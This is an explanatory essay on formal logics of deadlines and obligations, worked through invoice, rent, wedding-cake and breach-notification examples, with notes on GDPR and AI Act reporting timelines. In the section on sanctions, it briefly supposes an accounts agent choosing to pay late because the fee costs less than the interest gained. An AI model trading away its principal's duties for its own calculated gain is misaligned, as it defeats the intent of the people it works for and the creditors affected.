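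An ordering rule can also be read as a duty not to do the second thing until the first is done. Under the traffic rule, drivers must signal before turning, so they must not turn until they have signalled. Broersen uses this to define maintenance obligations. A duty to keep *φ* true until *ψ* occurs is a duty to have *ψ* occur before *φ* becomes false. The bank customer who must keep a positive balance for 30 days has to reach the end of the thirtieth day before the balance drops below zero. The drop below zero serves as the deadline, and the end of the 30 days is the result that must come before it.

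The formula can express how strictly a rule is enforced because it includes the penalty. If the penalty *ξ* can never be true, the obligation holds only when the agent cannot ensure that it reaches *δ* without *ρ*. Broersen describes such a norm as a hard constraint on behaviour and no longer really a norm. A payment system that rejects every transfer without a second signature works like this. If *ξ* is always true, the penalty no longer separates good conduct from bad, and the formula holds for any result.

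The plain strategic definition still produces a duty in the three-state example, because the agent has no strategy for reaching 1 April without having paid. Broersen removes such duties with a "deliberate" version, under which an agent has a duty only if it also has a strategy for not complying. Because payment is already settled in the example, the agent has no such strategy and therefore no duty. This corrects the error that the causal definition leaves in place.

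Uncertain events remain a problem. The baker cannot ensure that the wedding takes place, so she has no strategy for reaching it without a cake and without a penalty. Under the plain definition, she therefore has a duty to deliver the cake. She also has a duty to paint the church, because she has no strategy for reaching the wedding with the church unpainted either. Broersen calls this result counter-intuitive and uses the deliberate version to avoid it. But the deliberate version also removes the duty to deliver the cake, because the baker cannot ensure that there will be a wedding without a cake. For an event that other people may cancel, the plain definition gives the better answer.

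Broersen offers another variant, based on Kant's principle that "ought" implies "can", in which an agent has a duty only if it has a strategy for achieving *ρ* in time. This variant lets an agent escape a duty by delaying. Suppose a transfer takes four hours and the agent has done nothing by 23:00 on 31 March, an hour before the deadline. It can no longer pay on time, so under this variant it no longer has the duty. Under the causal definition, the duty stays in force until midnight and the agent is certain to violate it. That is more useful to a finance director, who would want to know at 23:00 that the company still has to pay and will be late.

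### Which duties follow from others

An agent often has to work out further duties from the ones it has. The definitions differ on whether a strict duty includes a looser one and whether the agent can combine two duties into a single task.

| Inference | Simple | Causal | Strategic |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a duty to pay and send a payment notice to a duty to pay | Valid | Invalid | Valid |
| From a duty to pay by 31 March to a duty to pay by 30 April | Valid | Invalid | Invalid |
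| From two duties with one deadline to a duty to have both results at once | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid |

If an agent must have paid the supplier and sent a notice by 31 March, it seems clear that it must have paid by 31 March. This follows under the simple definition, provided that an agent who brings about two results together brings about each of them, because an agent that hasn't paid hasn't done both and is therefore in violation. It doesn't follow under the causal definition. If the agent pays but sends no notice, the combined duty implies a violation, whereas a separate duty to pay would require that there be none. This counts against the causal definition more than against the inference.

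Less obviously, under the simple definition a duty to pay an invoice by 30 April follows from a duty to pay it by 31 March. This holds if the deadline condition is "it is 1 April or later", which stays true once it has become true. If the invoice is still unpaid on 1 May, the simple definition requires a violation then too, because the condition still holds and the agent still hasn't paid. The inference fails under the causal definition because the violation occurs on 1 April, and a duty to pay by 30 April would require that there be no violation in April.

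Under Broersen's definition, the penalty matters only when the deadline condition first becomes true. The company might be liable for a late fee on 1 April that the supplier waives before 1 May. The agent would then reach 1 May without having paid and without a penalty, so a duty to pay by 1 April doesn't imply a duty to pay by 1 May. Broersen lists the corresponding formula as not valid.

The later deadline makes little difference while the agent still has time to meet the earlier one. But a program that reports violations should not count derived duties. If it treated 30 April, 31 May and 30 June as further deadlines for the same payment, it would report a new violation every month for one overdue invoice.

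Under all three definitions, two duties do not imply a single duty to meet both at the same time, an inference logicians call agglomeration. Suppose that at some time in March a company must show its bank 50,000 euros in its current account, and at some time in March it must show the tax office 50,000 euros in a separate tax account. The company has 60,000 euros. Its agent puts 50,000 euros in the current account on 5 March and moves them to the tax account on 20 March. This meets both duties, though the two accounts never hold 50,000 euros each at the same time. An agent that merged the duties would look for 100,000 euros and report a conflict that doesn't exist.

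Merging two obligations into one that requires both results at the same time goes wrong when a result can lapse before the deadline. For example, the agent may have to unlock the ledger at some time before 1 April and also lock it at some time before then. It can do both, but the ledger cannot be locked and unlocked at once. Two invoices do not cause this difficulty, because a paid invoice stays paid, so both results hold once the agent has paid the second.

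In standard deontic logic, which has no deadlines, "you must do *p*" and "you must do *q*" together imply "you must do *p* and *q*". Broersen's list of valid formulas includes this merger for obligations whose deadline is the present moment, because the agent must then have both results at that moment or incur one of the penalties. A longer performance window lets the agent do one thing after the other, so it should not merge duties just because they share a deadline.

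### Steps, continuous time and commands

The definitions so far come from earlier work that represented the start of an obligation more explicitly. Dignum and Kuiper (1997), in *Combining dynamic deontic logic and temporal logic for the specification of deadlines*, treat an agent's agenda as a set of obligations with time limits, which the agent keeps checking to decide what to do next. Their logic can express that an obligation starts at a certain time or event, and that the agent must act immediately, as soon as possible, before a deadline, or periodically. *Governing Governance* (2017), which reviews earlier logics of this kind, includes the form $O(\alpha < \rho < \delta)$, an obligation conditional on *α* to do *ρ* before *δ*. For invoice 17, that could be written as $O(\textit{received} < \textit{pay} < \textit{april})$. Unlike $O_a(\rho \le \delta)$, this form includes the event that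 starts the duty.

In *Specifying Deadlines with Continuous Time Using Deontic and Temporal Logic*, Dignum and Kuiper (1998) say that these notions combine fairly easily when time moves in steps, but that the same definitions fail when time is dense, meaning that there is always another moment between any two. They therefore build a new framework in which time is dense and branches.

The step-based definitions fail in dense time because $E_a\rho$ means that *ρ* holds at the next moment, and dense time has no next moment. A definition that relies on a first moment when *δ* holds can also fail. If *δ* is "it is later than midnight", there is no first moment, because for any time after midnight there is an earlier one that is also after midnight. "It is midnight or later" does have a first moment, so a small difference in wording can decide whether the definition works.

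Actions also take time in a dense model. Dignum and colleagues note that this would allow a program to establish a violation before the deadline, once the agent can no longer achieve the result in time. For the four-hour transfer, a model with whole-day steps shows nothing wrong on 31 March, but a continuous model shows at 20:01 that payment will be late. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk later showed that real-time deadlines can be handled by a conservative extension of the usual step-based models, which adds to them without changing their existing results.

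Recent work again models time as a series of steps, with more complete mathematical results. Rong and Ding (2025), in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (STIT stands for "sees to it that"), combine an "ought" operator for each agent with operators for "next" and "until". They prove that their axioms yield exactly the formulas true in all models of the intended kind, and that a procedure can always decide whether a formula is one of them. The procedure may be very slow, since their rough upper limit on its memory use is doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

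Rong and Ding express the difference between validity time and reference time through the order of the operators. For a promise to do something one day, without naming the day, they write *FO*, "at some time it will be obligatory", rather than *OF*, "it is obligatory that at some time". This avoids Broersen's problem, because the agent can violate the duty once it arises. But it moves the onset to an unknown later moment, so the promise need not create any duty on the day the person makes it.

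For a fixed date, they suggest repeating the "next" operator, whose position also matters. If steps are days and thirty "next" operators come before "ought", the agent has no duty until day 30. If they come after "ought", the agent has the duty now, but must do more to fulfil it. Under this semantics, an agent ought to bring about a result if every currently permitted action guarantees it, whatever the agent does later. Taken literally, this means the agent would have to ensure on 1 March that the supplier has its money on 31 March, for instance by making a transfer that nobody can cancel. Neither order by itself captures the ordinary 30-day duty, which the agent has from the start and may perform on any day up to the deadline.

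Rong and Ding acknowledge that their logic has no account of how norms persist. It does not connect one day's duties to the next day's, so if the agent ought to pay on 5 March and does not, it does not follow that the agent ought to pay on 6 March. Anyone who uses the logic has to add that connection as a separate assumption. Broersen's logic does include a persistence principle, under which an agent that has an obligation now cannot guarantee by its own choices alone that the obligation lapses before *ρ* or *δ* occurs.

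All of these definitions take the violations and penalties in the tree as given. They specify what must be true for the agent to have a duty on 10 March, but not how an instruction makes it true. Ju and Grilletti add that step in *A Dynamic Approach to Temporal Normative Logic*. Their models are also trees of possible futures, in which some states count as bad, and a command makes more states bad. If the company orders the agent to pay invoice 17 by 31 March, a state in which 1 April begins with the invoice unpaid becomes bad. The agent's possible futures are the same as before, but it now has a duty to avoid the ones that include that state.

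## What starts an obligation, and what a repeated trigger does

The rule "pay each invoice within 30 days of receipt" can be said to start at three different times. In the opening timeline, these include 2 February, when the rule comes into force, and 1 March, when the obligation to pay invoice 17 arises. Logicians use the term "detachment" for a trigger's creation of an obligation, because a particular obligation separates from the general rule.

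The performance window can open even later. If the supplier is changing banks, it may be unable to accept money before 11 March. The agent already has the duty on 5 March, but a transfer made that day would be returned, so the window runs from 11 to 31 March.

### State triggers and event triggers

Hindriks and van Riemsdijk write the three parts of a norm as a triple

$$(c,\ \varphi,\ \mathit{ttf})$$

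where *c* is the trigger, *φ* is the result and *ttf* is the time to fulfil. The norm detaches an obligation when *c* is true and *φ* is not. For invoice 17, *c* is "invoice 17 has arrived", *φ* is "the company has paid invoice 17" and *ttf* is 30 days. The time can be zero, as for a hotel employee who must unlock the entrance as soon as a guest is standing at it.

The triple has no element for a performance window that opens after the duty arises, so in this model the agent may perform as soon as it has the duty. The model's set of norms is also fixed, so it does not represent the day on which a norm comes into force.

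An invoice that arrived on 20 January may still be unpaid when the company gives its rule on 2 February. Whether the agent must pay it under the rule depends on the type of trigger. An event trigger, such as "an invoice arrives", occurs at a single moment. The invoice arrived before the rule existed, so the rule creates no duty to pay it. A state trigger, such as "the mailbox holds an unpaid invoice", lasts as long as the state does. The mailbox still holds the invoice on 2 February, so the agent acquires a duty that day, with a deadline 30 days later, on 4 March. "Within 30 days of receipt" reads more like an event trigger, so a company that wants its agent to clear a backlog should say so and set a date.

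In *Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus* (Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap, 2026), only actions create obligations, so the triggers are events. In the paper's example, unlocking a door creates a duty to lock it, which lasts until something explicitly ends it. No obligations exist at the start, so a door that was already unlocked, like the January invoice, creates no duty. The duty to lock the door has no deadline, so the question of whether a second unlocking would move it doesn't arise.

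Hindriks and van Riemsdijk choose state triggers because a state can record that an event has happened, so states cover both kinds of trigger. But a state trigger can keep firing. "Invoice 17 has arrived" is still true on 2 March and every day after, so the norm could detach a new obligation each day, with a new 30-day deadline.

It is easy to build this mistake into an AI agent. Suppose the harness starts the agent every morning and gives it the rule and the contents of the mailbox. On 1 March the agent works out a deadline of 31 March. On 15 March, if it counts from the day on which it reads the invoice, it gets 14 April. It has 30 days left every morning and never has to pay. (An agent that isn't running when the trigger occurs has a different problem, which comes later.)

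### Alarms and announcements

Hindriks and van Riemsdijk call this problem deadline shifting, and they compare two evacuations to show that a shift is sometimes right. In the first, people must leave a building within 10 minutes if the alarm rings, and the alarm keeps ringing. They argue that the continued ringing should not move the deadline. In the second, someone announces over a loudspeaker that everyone has to leave within 10 minutes, and repeats the announcement two minutes later. Here, they say, the second announcement arguably makes the deadline two minutes later.

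| Time | Alarm | Announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | Starts ringing; deadline 14:10 | First announcement; deadline 14:10 |
| 14:02 | Still ringing; deadline 14:10 | Second announcement; deadline 14:12 |
| 14:11 | Anyone still inside is in violation | Anyone still inside has one minute left |

Two relations between norms produce these results. A norm blocks another if the second cannot create an obligation while one from the first is outstanding. A norm cancels another if it removes an outstanding obligation created by the other when it applies. A norm can also block or cancel itself. The alarm norm blocks itself, so the ringing at 14:02 adds nothing to the obligation from 14:00. The announcement norm cancels itself, so at 14:02 a deadline of 14:12 replaces the one of 14:10. If a norm both blocks and cancels itself, blocking takes precedence and the deadline doesn't move.

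Cancelling can also bring a deadline forward. If at 14:03 a fire officer orders everyone to leave within two minutes, that order can cancel the earlier obligation and set a deadline of 14:05.

Repeating the announcement only arguably extends the deadline. The speaker may have repeated it only because some people hadn't heard it, in which case those who heard it the first time should still leave by 14:10. Saying "leave by 14:10" avoids the question, because repeating a clock time doesn't change it.

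If each announcement postpones the deadline, repeating it every two minutes forever would mean the obligation is never violated. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk therefore require every chain of shifts to be finite. They show that, if norms cancel only themselves, an obligation that nobody fulfils then eventually leads to a violation. This guarantee is weak in practice because a finite chain can be very long. A thousand repetitions at two-minute intervals would postpone the deadline by more than 33 hours. A rule that allows extensions should therefore also set a final limit, such as "and in any case by 14:20".

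Blocking also has a gap. Suppose an employee leaves the building at 14:05 and goes back in at 14:07 to fetch a laptop, with the alarm still ringing. Leaving discharged the first obligation, so no outstanding obligation blocks a new one. Under the model's definitions, the norm applies again and the employee has until 14:17 to leave, which is clearly not what a fire officer would want.

### An invoice that arrives twice

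Invoice 17 arrives on 1 March, and the supplier sends it again on 11 March. If the payment rule blocks itself, the deadline is still 31 March. If it cancels itself, the deadline moves to 10 April.

Blocking seems right for an exact copy. A supplier that sends a second copy probably wants its money sooner, and under cancelling the company could extend its own deadline by asking for another copy every few weeks. But if the supplier corrects a wrong amount by sending a new invoice for 4,560 euros on 11 March, the old duty should normally end and a duty to pay the new amount should run until 10 April. The company can write this as two norms, one for ordinary invoices that blocks itself and one for corrections that cancels the first. The agent then has to work out whether the second email contains a copy or a correction.

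If the agent pays on 20 March and the copy of the invoice arrives on 25 March, blocking doesn't prevent a second payment, because no obligation is outstanding when the copy arrives. The condition that a norm creates no obligation when its result is already true does prevent it, but only if the result names the invoice. If the agent's software gives each incoming email a new number and treats it as a separate bill, the copy creates a second duty to pay 4,650 euros.

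A returned payment raises the same problem as the forgotten laptop. Suppose the agent sends the money on 20 March and the bank returns it on 22 March because the account number was wrong. With the state trigger "the mailbox holds an unpaid invoice", the norm applies again on 22 March and the new deadline is 21 April. With the event trigger "an invoice arrives", no new invoice has arrived, so the agent no longer has a duty to pay. The supplier would expect the original deadline of 31 March, since it has not been paid. The simplest fix is to define the result as "the supplier has the money for invoice 17, and the bank can no longer return it". The transfer of 20 March then doesn't discharge the obligation, so the deadline stays at 31 March with either trigger.

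### Rent and other recurring duties

Suppose the company also rents a warehouse for 900 euros a month. One norm in the lease creates a new obligation every month, and the agent has to tell these obligations apart, so the result has to name the month. If the result is just "the company has paid the rent", the payment for May makes it true, and in Hindriks and van Riemsdijk's model the norm then creates no duty for June.

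Their model records each obligation with its deadline, so it can distinguish some obligations that have the same content. In their example, someone has two weeks to pay a 50-euro fine and receives a second 50-euro fine within that time. If the fines arrive on 1 and 8 March, the deadlines are 15 and 22 March, so the model can hold both obligations. But the model ends an obligation as soon as its result is true, whatever the deadline. If both fines have the result "the driver has paid 50 euros", one payment on 10 March discharges both. Two such fines on the same day would also have the same deadline, so the model would hold only one obligation. To avoid both problems, each result has to specify which fine has been paid.

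*Linking sanctions to norms in practice* discusses the case of rent. Under the causal definition, a tenant who paid May's rent on time could never violate the obligation to pay June's. The newer logic labels each violation with the norm, the agent, the time from which the duty counted and the time of the violation, so the same tenant can violate the same clause in both May and June.

The logic decides whether a tenant has missed a deadline partly by comparing the number of deadlines that have passed with the number of payments and earlier violations. A tenant who pays twice in May is therefore also covered for June. However, counting payments doesn't show which month each one was for. If the tenant misses May's deadline, pays 900 euros on 10 June and then pays nothing more, the logic finds a violation for May and none for June. A landlord who put the money toward the oldest debt, as the French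 allocation rule does, would consider June unpaid.

The logic still can't represent two deadlines at once because of how it creates obligations. The first obligation begins when the norm becomes active, and each later one begins at the previous deadline. An obligation also exists only if no new violation of its norm can occur before its deadline. A tenant who hasn't paid May's rent might still miss its deadline, so, as the paper acknowledges, the tenant has no duty to pay June's rent until May's rent is paid or its deadline has passed.

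This does little harm if each month's rent falls due before the next month begins, but it matters when the performance windows overlap. If the duty to pay each month's rent arises on the first of the month and the lease allows 45 days to pay, May's deadline is 15 June and June's is 16 July. On 5 June, with neither month paid, the company has two duties worth 1,800 euros in total, but the logic contains only May's, worth 900 euros.

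Some monitoring systems the paper reviews avoid this by creating a norm instance, a separate record for each occasion on which a norm applies. The record needs an identifier that stays the same as long as the debt exists. The lease and the month would identify a rent debt, and the supplier and the invoice number would identify a debt on an invoice. The deadline is a poor identifier because a landlord can extend it without creating a new debt.

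### Triggers that depend on knowledge

Some duties begin when somebody learns of an event, which may be long after it happened. Article 33 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires organisations to report most personal data breaches to a regulator without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of them. If an intruder copies a company's customer records in January and the company discovers this in June, the 72 hours begin in June.

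Under official guidance on the article, an organisation is aware once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. After a first warning, it may briefly investigate whether there was a breach, and it doesn't count as aware during that time. If an employee loses a USB stick with unencrypted customer data, the company is aware when it realises that the stick is missing, even if it never learns whether anyone read the files. If the company suspects a network intrusion, it becomes aware when it confirms that the intruder reached personal data.

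A company cannot gain time by refusing to investigate. Under the guidance, it must have measures to detect breaches and must follow up any initial alert, and a slow response could itself count as a failure to notify. An alert therefore creates a duty to investigate, while the 72-hour duty to notify begins only once the company is reasonably certain that a breach has occurred.

It can be hard to prove when that certainty arose. Tavares, in *Comments on Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR*, calls "aware" a bit vague and asks whether a company needs evidence of when it became aware or can simply state the date in its report.

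An AI agent makes the moment an obligation arises easier to prove but harder to define. In a hypothetical case, an agent monitoring a company's servers flags an unusual download at 02:00 on Saturday 7 March. By 02:20 it has matched the files to the customer database and recorded that someone copied customer data to an outside server. A technician reads the record at 09:00 on Monday and confirms the finding at 13:00.

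| Event that might count as awareness | Time of the event | End of the 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| The agent flags the download | Saturday 02:00 | Tuesday 02:00 |
| The agent records its finding | Saturday 02:20 | Tuesday 02:20 |
| The technician reads the finding | Monday 09:00 | Thursday 09:00 |
| The technician confirms it | Monday 13:00 | Thursday 13:00 |

The first row is too early under the guidance, because an unusual download may be harmless. Choosing between the agent's finding and the technician's confirmation is harder. The guidance mentions log analysers as tools for raising alerts, and expects the company to report detected breaches to management. This fits a tool that only flags downloads better than it fits an agent that also investigates them.

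One argument for counting from 02:20 is that the duty belongs to the company, and the company's own system had by then reached a specific and well-supported conclusion. Also, if only a person's knowledge counted, a company could postpone its deadline by leaving its agent's reports unread. But automated systems raise false alarms, and it is odd to call a company reasonably certain of something none of its staff has checked. The agent's past accuracy probably ought to matter.

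The company can avoid most of the difficulty by having the agent call someone at 02:20 and counting the 72 hours from then. The 55 hours between the first alert and the technician's arrival would be hard to defend under either reading. The rule should also apply only once per breach, so that another alert on Sunday about the same breach doesn't restart the 72 hours.

### Awareness and cause in the AI Act

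Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, in Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024), sets two triggers for one report. The provider, the company that supplies a high-risk AI system, must report a serious incident involving the system immediately once it establishes a causal link between the two, or a reasonable likelihood of one. In any event, it must report within 15 days after it or, "where applicable", the deployer (the organisation using the system) becomes aware of the incident.

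For example, a provider learns on 1 March that a patient came to harm while a hospital was using its system. The provider must report by 16 March at the latest. If its engineers conclude on 5 March that the system probably caused the harm, it must report at once. If they are still investigating on 16 March, it must report anyway. An agent instructed only to "report serious incidents within 15 days" would miss the earlier duty.

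The definition of a serious incident complicates this because it already includes causation. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to certain kinds of harm. On a strict reading, a provider could not be aware of a serious incident until it knew that its system had led to the harm. By then it would have to report immediately, so the 15-day limit would hardly ever matter. The words "in any event" make more sense if awareness can come before the causal finding. A provider would be safer counting the 15 days from when it learns of the harm and of its system's possible involvement.

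It is also unclear whose awareness counts. If the hospital knows on 1 March but tells the provider only on 9 March, the provider's deadline could be 16 March or 24 March. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, which summarises the European Commission's draft guidance, counts from the provider's awareness and so supports the later date. The article's phrase "where applicable" may refer only to cases in which the deployer has to report, but the wording could also support the earlier date, so a provider would do well to require its customers to pass on incidents the same day.

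Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. Holistic AI's *Article 113* gives the Act's application dates as amended this year. The amendments postponed sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, but not Article 73, which is in Chapter IX. However, the postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk. Those rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by the product laws in Annex I.

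Article 73 concerns only high-risk systems, so it probably creates no reporting duties before December 2027, although the amended text doesn't say so. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), fits this reading, since it calls for article 73's requirements to be carried over into machinery law by 2 August 2028, to match the start of the high-risk rules.

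Some systems may stay outside the duty after those dates. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, systems on the market before the relevant date generally come under the high-risk obligations only if their design changes significantly afterwards. If a provider releases a system for an Annex III use in November 2027 and never changes it, article 73 might not require the provider to report a serious incident in 2029.

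## What happens at the deadline and after it

If invoice 17 is still unpaid when April begins, the agent has broken the 30-day rule and still has to pay. A baker who hasn't delivered a wedding cake by the time of the wedding has also missed a deadline, but delivering it the next day would be no use. The words "by" and "within" don't show whether a task should still be done after its deadline.

Governatori and colleagues classify deadlines by whether the party must achieve or maintain something, whether the duty persists after the deadline, whether a breach brings an explicit sanction, and whether the deadline limits an obligation or a permission. They write each type as a small set of rules, starting with the invoice example.

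### The invoice in notation

In their notation, $\mathrm{OBL}\,\textit{pay}:[0,30]$ means that there is an obligation to pay on each day from day 0 to day 30, and *max* is the last moment in the model. The rules for the invoice are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\textit{get invoice}:t_1 &\Rightarrow \mathrm{OBL}\,\textit{pay}:[t_1,\mathit{max}]\\
\mathrm{OBL}\,\textit{pay}:t_2,\ \textit{pay}:t_2 &\leadsto \neg\mathrm{OBL}\,\textit{pay}:t_2+1\\
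\textit{get invoice}:t_1,\ \mathrm{OBL}\,\textit{pay}:t_1+31 &\Rightarrow \mathit{viol}(\mathit{inv}):t_1+31
\end{aligned}
$$

A double arrow marks a defeasible rule, whose conclusion holds unless a contrary rule defeats it. A wavy arrow marks a defeater, which can block a conclusion but cannot prove the opposite. Defeasible rules make it possible to distinguish an exception from a violation. If the supplier agrees on 20 March to wait until 15 April for payment, a stronger rule can override the violation rule, so that a payment on 10 April is on time.

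If the company pays on day 20, the rules should end the duty at day 21. But as printed, the middle rule blocks the duty only on day 21. On day 22 nothing blocks the opening rule, so the duty returns, and a violation follows on day 31 although the company has paid. *On the Representation of Deadlines in a Rental Agreement* (Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues, 2007), a companion paper on a marina contract, writes the same rule with the ending $[t+1,\mathit{max}]$, which would keep the duty blocked from day 21 onward.

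If the company never pays, the duty continues until *max* with no further deadline. The violation rule applies only on day 31, so under these rules a payment on day 32 has the same consequences as one on day 300. A creditor who cares about the difference has to add daily interest or a further deadline.

### Duties to keep something true

A customer who must keep a positive balance for 30 days after opening an account has a maintenance obligation:

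$$
\begin{aligned}
\textit{open account}:t_1 &\Rightarrow \mathrm{OBL}\,\textit{positive}:[t_1,t_1+30]\\
\mathrm{OBL}\,\textit{positive}:t_2,\ \neg\textit{positive}:t_2 &\Rightarrow \mathit{viol}(\mathit{pos}):t_2
\end{aligned}
$$

No rule ends this duty early, because meeting it on one day doesn't discharge it. The deadline also has a different role. Nonpayment of the invoice becomes a violation after the deadline, whereas the customer can violate the balance duty only before the deadline, which ends it.

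The violation rule checks each day separately. If the account is overdrawn from day 20 to day 30, each of those eleven days is a violation. If the customer clears the overdraft on day 25, the last violation is on day 24. Governatori later defined a maintenance obligation as violated if the required state is missing at any point in the period, which gives one verdict for the whole period. That is enough for an auditor checking whether the customer complied, but less useful to an agent managing the account, because after one overdrawn day the verdict can't get worse and the agent has no reason to restore the balance.

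Many prohibitions are maintenance obligations, and some end with an event instead of a date. Governatori cites an Australian rule that bars a telephone company from taking credit action over a disputed amount while it knows the customer's complaint is unresolved and under investigation. An accounts agent might similarly be told not to pay a disputed invoice until somebody settles the dispute.

### Duties that end at the deadline

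The wedding cake shows that some achievement obligations don't persist. The rule that creates the duty now includes its end:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\textit{order}:t_1,\ \textit{wedding}:t_2 &\Rightarrow \mathrm{OBL}\,\textit{cake}:[t_1,t_2]\\
\textit{wedding}:t_2,\ \mathrm{OBL}\,\textit{cake}:t_2 &\Rightarrow \mathit{viol}(\mathit{wed}):t_2
\end{aligned}
$$

Delivery has a termination rule like the one for the invoice. Suppose the couple order the cake on day 0, the wedding is on day 12 and no cake arrives. The baker's duty to deliver lasts through day 12. The baker violates it on day 12 and no longer has to deliver from day 13.

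With steps of one day, these rules also penalise a baker who delivers on the morning of the wedding. Delivery on day 12 ends the duty only from day 13, so the duty is still in force on the day of the wedding. Steps of an hour would avoid this. *Proving Regulatory Compliance* (2021), which studies how hard it is for a computer to check business processes against obligations, uses a different definition. The result must occur at or after the trigger, and the deadline condition must not have held at any moment before the result. A cake that arrives in the same step as the wedding is then on time. Programs using different definitions could therefore classify the same delivery differently, which is a good reason to give an hour in the instruction.

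Governatori and colleagues say that whether an obligation persists after its deadline depends on conventions about the deadline's purpose. The duty to "deliver forty chairs by 12 June" persists if the chairs are for a new office, but probably lapses if they are for a party on 12 June. An agent that has only the instruction can't tell which case applies, and might deliver the chairs the day after the party.

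Governatori calls an obligation that survives its violation "perdurant". (In his terminology, "persistent" means only that an obligation lasts for a period instead of a single moment.) His example is again the telephone company's duty to acknowledge complaints. One clause requires the acknowledgement and a subordinate clause sets the deadline, so a company that misses the deadline has broken the subordinate clause but still has to acknowledge the complaint. A drafter can copy this structure by writing "Pay every invoice. Payment must arrive within 30 days of receipt." An agent that has missed the deadline can hardly conclude from these sentences that it no longer has to pay.

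His formal definition counts a perdurant obligation as violated if the party has not performed by some point within the obligation's period. His explanation makes clear that this point must be the deadline. If it could be any point, a payment on day 20 would be a violation because the company had paid nothing by day 5.

### Sanctions and the duties they create

An explicit sanction is a consequence that a rule attaches to a violation. Governatori and colleagues give three that work in different ways:

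$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathit{viol}(\mathit{inv}):t &\Rightarrow \mathrm{OBL}\,\textit{pay fine}:[t,\mathit{max}]\\
\mathit{viol}(\mathit{pos}):t &\Rightarrow \textit{account blocked}:[t,\mathit{max}]\\
\mathit{viol}(\mathit{wed}):t,\ \mathrm{OBL}\,\textit{pay}:[t,\mathit{max}] &\Rightarrow \neg\mathrm{OBL}\,\textit{pay}:[t+1,\mathit{max}]
\end{aligned}
$$

If invoice 17 is unpaid, the company owes a fine from day 31 in addition to the bill. Paying the fine is a secondary duty, which logicians call a contrary-to-duty obligation because it arises only when someone has broken another duty. The bank's sanction is to block the account from day 20, which requires no further act by the customer. The sanction against the baker ends someone else's duty, since the couple no longer have to pay for the cake from day 13.

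The sanction for the cake works only if it can override the couple's duty to pay. The worked example lists that duty as a fact. Facts are indisputable in this logic, and its proof conditions don't let a defeasible rule remove them. An agent that stored "pay the baker 300 euros" as a fact would therefore pay even if the cake never came. The paper also allows the duty to come from an ordinary rule that ranks below the sanction, which gives the intended result.

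Blocking an overdrawn account can prevent the customer from meeting the obligation that the block is meant to enforce. If the block stops deposits as well as withdrawals, a customer who is overdrawn on day 20 can't restore the balance on day 25, and the violations continue to day 30 whatever the customer does.

A fine also needs its own deadline. The rule above sets none, so a debtor can put off paying forever. Governatori and colleagues expect lawmakers to add further deadlines, creating a cascade of obligations. In such a cascade, Governatori counts a violation as compensated if the party meets every obligation in the violation's list of compensations, or if any missed one is itself compensated. Suppose a late payer owes a fee of 40 euros by 30 April, and a further 100 euros if it misses that date. A company that skips the 40 and pays the 100 has compensated for both the missed fee and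 the original late payment. He also offers a stricter version, in which missing the 40-euro fee leaves the original violation uncompensated.

In his account, a process whose violations are all compensated still counts as compliant, so the list has to include the bill itself. If it contained only the 40-euro fee, a company could pay the fee, never pay the 4,650 euros, and pass the check.

An agent might also treat the late fee as the price of extra time. If holding the cash until May earns 60 euros, paying late with a 40-euro fee leaves the company 20 euros better off. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (2025) describes agents that reason about penalties, partly so that policy makers can simulate people who break rules. According to its review of earlier work, most approaches assume that agents always comply. A company that doesn't want its accounts agent to make this trade should tell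 it that late payment is unacceptable even with the fee, because a formula that lists only duties and fees doesn't include that information.

Some formal models don't cover what happens at the deadline or after it. *Obligation-Producing Actions*, the 2026 model in which unlocking a door creates a duty to lock it, leaves violations and secondary duties to future work.

### Permissions that expire

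A shop that accepts returned goods for 30 days after delivery grants a permission:

$$\textit{delivery}:t \Rightarrow \mathrm{PERM}\,\textit{return product}:[t,t+30]$$

Only the shop has a duty, which is to take the goods back if the customer returns them in time.

People still say they "must" return something within 30 days. Governatori and colleagues explain this with the example of a traveller who wants to get to Rome when the last train there leaves at 22:05. The traveller has no obligation to catch that train, but there is no other way to get there. Likewise, if the finance director tells the agent to return a faulty scanner and names no date, the end of the shop's return period becomes the agent's practical deadline. An agent that looked only for obligations with dates would not notice this deadline.

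A permission can also cover a continuing state, as when a bank lets customers stay overdrawn for at most 30 consecutive days. A customer who stays overdrawn longer commits a violation, and the bank may charge 10% interest. The paper's rule permits the overdraft for $[t_1,t_1+30]$, where $t_1$ is the day the balance first goes negative. That interval includes both ends and so contains 31 days, one more than the wording allows.

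The four choices give sixteen combinations, of which the paper keeps nine.

| What the deadline limits | Explicit sanction | Persists | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to achieve | Yes | Yes | Invoice, with a fine for lateness |
| Duty to achieve | Yes | No | Wedding cake, with release from the price |
| Duty to achieve | No | Yes | Invoice, with no fine |
| Duty to achieve | No | No | Guests must arrive before dinner |
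| Duty to maintain | Yes | No | Positive balance, or the bank blocks the account |
| Duty to maintain | No | No | Positive balance |
| Permission to do something | No | No | Return of goods |
| Permission to stay in a state | Yes | No | Overdraft, then interest |
| Permission to stay in a state | No | No | Overdraft |

The other seven are ruled out for two reasons. A customer who doesn't use a right to return goods has done nothing the shop could punish, and a permission or a maintenance obligation ends at its deadline by definition. A bank could still require an overdrawn customer to make up the missed days after day 30, but that would be a new duty with its own rule.

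The marina contract is a small test of the scheme on a real document. It gives a renter a berth from 1 April to 1 November and requires payment within ten weekdays of the invoice. Governatori and colleagues found both achievement and maintenance obligations in it, mostly with explicit sanctions. None of the achievement obligations ended at its deadline, and there were no permissions beyond the absence of a prohibition. One contract can't show how common each type is, but it suggests that an agent handling ordinary bills should assume a missed duty persists.

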